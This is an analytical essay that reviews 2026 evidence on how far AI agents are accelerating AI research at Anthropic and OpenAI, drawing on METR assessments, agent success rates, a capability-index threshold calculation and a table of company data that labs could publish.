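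Anthropic has reported the steepest rise. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI's share of the code Anthropic approved had already risen from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Evidently, AI can write most of a lab's code while people still direct most of its research and development.

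Even 26% does not imply a large speed-up by itself. If every research task is essential and AI did that 26% instantly, research would go only 35% faster, because the rest would still take people 74% of the old time. AI also helps people with much of the remaining work, so the real gain could be larger.

OpenAI measures how often its coding agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explained that a classifier, itself an AI agent, judges each outcome, and that OpenAI sorts tasks by how long a person would probably need. The company published a second set of results in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures for tasks that agents completed without human help:

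| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success depends more on the kind of task than on its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The table understates how much agents have improved if researchers now hand over harder work, and overstates it if they have learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

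Use of agents has grown faster than their success rate. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than its researchers. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. The median researcher's daily AI use, at list prices, rose from about $600 in August to $2,400 in October, partly because researchers switched to more expensive models. This increase fits the finding in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

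To keep their best coding agents, OpenAI's researchers would sacrifice 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute, going by the median answer. If a team can lose 40% of its people and still produce as much, each remaining person must be about 1.7 times as productive, which is a fairly modest gain. It is close to the gain of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a METR survey in May 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in April.

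AI agents contribute least to setting the direction of research. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In a more favourable comparison by Anthropic, its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Making good decisions within a project is probably easier than deciding which project to pursue.

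### Has progress left its earlier trend?

In March 2025, METR found that its time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The plot that METR replaced in November 2026 showed a doubling every four months, or eightfold growth a year, according to Newsroom America.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provides the replacement. Its full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that AI was still improving exponentially at some kinds of work but remained weaker at judgement than at coding.

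Benchmarks may also overstate how well AI does real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the time horizons implied by benchmark scores with those in OpenAI's and Google's records of real work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October.

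The change in the trend probably began with a human invention, reasoning models. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, one of them METR's. Two separate trends fit the data best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, when agents were too weak to do much research, so one new training method can change the growth rate without any software loop.

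A second break in the trend, at Anthropic in late 2025, is the best candidate so far for an effect of automated research. METR spent months examining the company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main finding was that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

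Outsiders can check little of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR warned that much of it could plausibly be read in several ways. The public evidence is mainly Anthropic's own version of an index of benchmark scores. Mowshowitz notes that the scores of released models alone could show a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The faster trend is clear only when the chart includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

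In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic may have scaled up reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced this training, and Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, by about the same factor. If AI's contributions to research had caused Anthropic's acceleration, one might expect a second doubling on top of the one from reasoning training. METR's redacted material may contain evidence against this explanation, but the public record does not rule it out.

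*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if METR's assessment is right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, so for overall progress to be twice as fast, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If research depends equally on labour and experiments, and compute for experiments is no larger than it would have been anyway, labour productivity must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also means that ideas become harder to find sooner, which raises the requirement to about tenfold by now. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

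OpenAI's data fit such a large gain poorly. The commenter Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that use of coding agents at OpenAI rose about tenfold after July and lines of code per person about eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher hardly grew. If the two companies work in similar ways, a doubling at Anthropic should be matched by some comparable gain at OpenAI. But the number of experiments per researcher is an imperfect test, because choosing better experiments would speed up research without increasing their number.

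The size of METR's estimate surprised many forecasters. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, so that a year's progress at the old pace would take four months. Superforecasters, people with strong records in general forecasting, gave 8%. Just over a year later, METR's central estimate for one company was a doubling, and its upper estimate was a tripling. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 15 to 30% during 2026. The superforecasters' 8% now looks low, although METR's estimate covers only one company over one year and does not settle whether the growth rate will triple by 2029.

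### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to calculate whether AI's help is already strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, three leading models score 166, 164 and 162, so one point is a small difference.

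Across models, the index rises by about 4.5 points when training compute doubles, so one more point takes about 17% more compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms are interchangeable with compute, so a lab with a fixed stock of chips needs algorithms that are 17% more efficient to gain a point. They estimate that r is 1, which means that a lab whose algorithms are 17% better needs 17% more research effort to keep improving them at the same rate. If the extra point raises research productivity by more than 17%, the next point comes sooner and the process is self-reinforcing.

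In general, the gain in research effort that each point must bring is

threshold = 1 / (r × 6.5)

which is 0.154 when r is 1. Cunningham and colleagues call this 15%, since they count growth in logarithms. In ordinary percentages it is the 17% above.

The estimate of the actual gain uses data about Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with the company's first coding agent. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI helped programmers, so the calculation starts from no gain and ends with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in April 2026. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, each point brought a gain of about 9%, well short of the threshold.

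Almost every input is uncertain. The fourfold figure is a self-report that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, objected to its sample size, wording and coarse questions, and concluded that it gave little evidence about overall risk. The engineers were also describing Mythos Preview, while the 16-point figure is for Opus 4.8. And a fourfold gain in people's work produces a smaller gain in research, because research also needs experiments. If labour has a weight of 0.6, as in Greenblatt's formula, the 9% figure falls to about 5%.

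The threshold itself depends on growth rates that nobody knows well:

| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth of research effort | r | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 0.7 | 23% |

The middle row uses Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic efficiency, at which 9% would already be enough. The bottom row shows the effect if research effort has been growing faster than estimates based on labs' staff and chips, which is plausible now that labs run so many agents. The 6.5 may also be too high. Models trained with more compute tend to be newer and have better algorithms, so a comparison across models may attribute some of the researchers' contribution to chips. A lower number would raise the threshold.

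The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. If the first eight points had raised productivity by only 2% each, the last eight would have had to raise it by almost 17% each, which is right at the threshold, to reach a fourfold total. The newer self-report of a twelvefold gain also suggests that the gain per point is rising. An increase from fourfold to twelvefold would clear the threshold if it came with fewer than about seven extra points. But the two self-reports may not be comparable, and staff who overestimated their gain in April could have done so again in the autumn.

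So the calibration cannot show which side of the line Anthropic is on. It is more useful as a method, because a company with good internal data could repeat it for every new model and track how the gain per point changes.

### Gains from algorithms or gains from chips?

The smoothing argument and the objection to it disagree about what happens on a fixed stock of chips, and no leading lab has had one. The capability index cannot make up for this, because it responds in the same way to more compute and to better algorithms. Suppose that training compute has been growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency tenfold, as Epoch AI estimates. Progress twice as fast on the index then means squaring the yearly growth of effective compute, which several combinations could achieve:

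| | Yearly growth of training compute | Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pace | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Twice the pace, all from algorithms | 5 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Twice the pace, from both | 25 | 100 | 2,500 |
| Twice the pace, all from chips | 250 | 10 | 2,500 |

The last row is far-fetched, but the third is possible for a year. A lab could reach 25-fold growth by acquiring five times as many chips and giving training runs five times their usual share of them. On the index, a lab quickly spending its hardware overhang would look much like one whose software loop had started. Anthropic tries to exclude this case in its safety policy, where the threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling of the pace plausibly caused by AI and not by extra compute. Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the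 threshold, but Cotra thinks the company already has.

Knowing how fast algorithms improved would answer only part of the question, because researchers also find algorithms by running experiments on chips. OpenAI's count of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company noted that its available compute had also grown significantly since 2025. The count alone doesn't show whether agents or additional chips caused the increase.

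One experiment by METR separates the effect of more AI labour from that of smarter AI. In July 2026, METR let agents spend increasing sums on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Human programmers' improvements cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. This was only one run on one problem. If the result is typical, a lab that used its spare chips to run more copies of today's agents would gain little, and a reserve of chips would matter mainly for experiments and for training better models.

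OpenAI's records also provide a rare measurement of how quickly a lab can move chips between uses. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning with models of that class fell by 59%, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by using other models instead. A lab that can redirect its chips within a week could release an internal reserve about as quickly once automated researchers had a use for it.

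Companies already hold most of the data that would separate the two sources of progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish much of it, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report such indicators to them and to outside auditors. The most useful items are:

| Company data | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Training compute of each model since 2024, with the later stages of training included | How much progress came from larger training runs |
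| Efficiency of new methods at several sizes of model | How much of their benefit depends on scale |
| Research spending each year on staff, experiments, data and running AI | Growth of research effort, and from it r |
| Productivity of teams randomly given newer or older models | How much each gain in capability adds to research |
| Progress of teams randomly given more labour or more compute | Whether researchers can replace experiments |
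| Share of research contributions that AI produces | How far automation has gone |
| Length of training runs and major experiments | Generation time |

The randomised trials would come closest to testing the objection directly, since a lab could hold each team's chips fixed while varying the AI. They are expensive, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest saving money by varying AI labour instead of human labour. It would be cheaper still for a lab to ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

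OpenAI has also proposed that labs publish indicators of this kind, though it gave no date for its own next update. Competition is an obstacle to publishing them. Anthropic said it redacted information that could help other developers move faster, as details of training methods could. Yearly totals for staff, experiments and agents would probably reveal much less, and they would replace the weakest guesses behind the 15% threshold.
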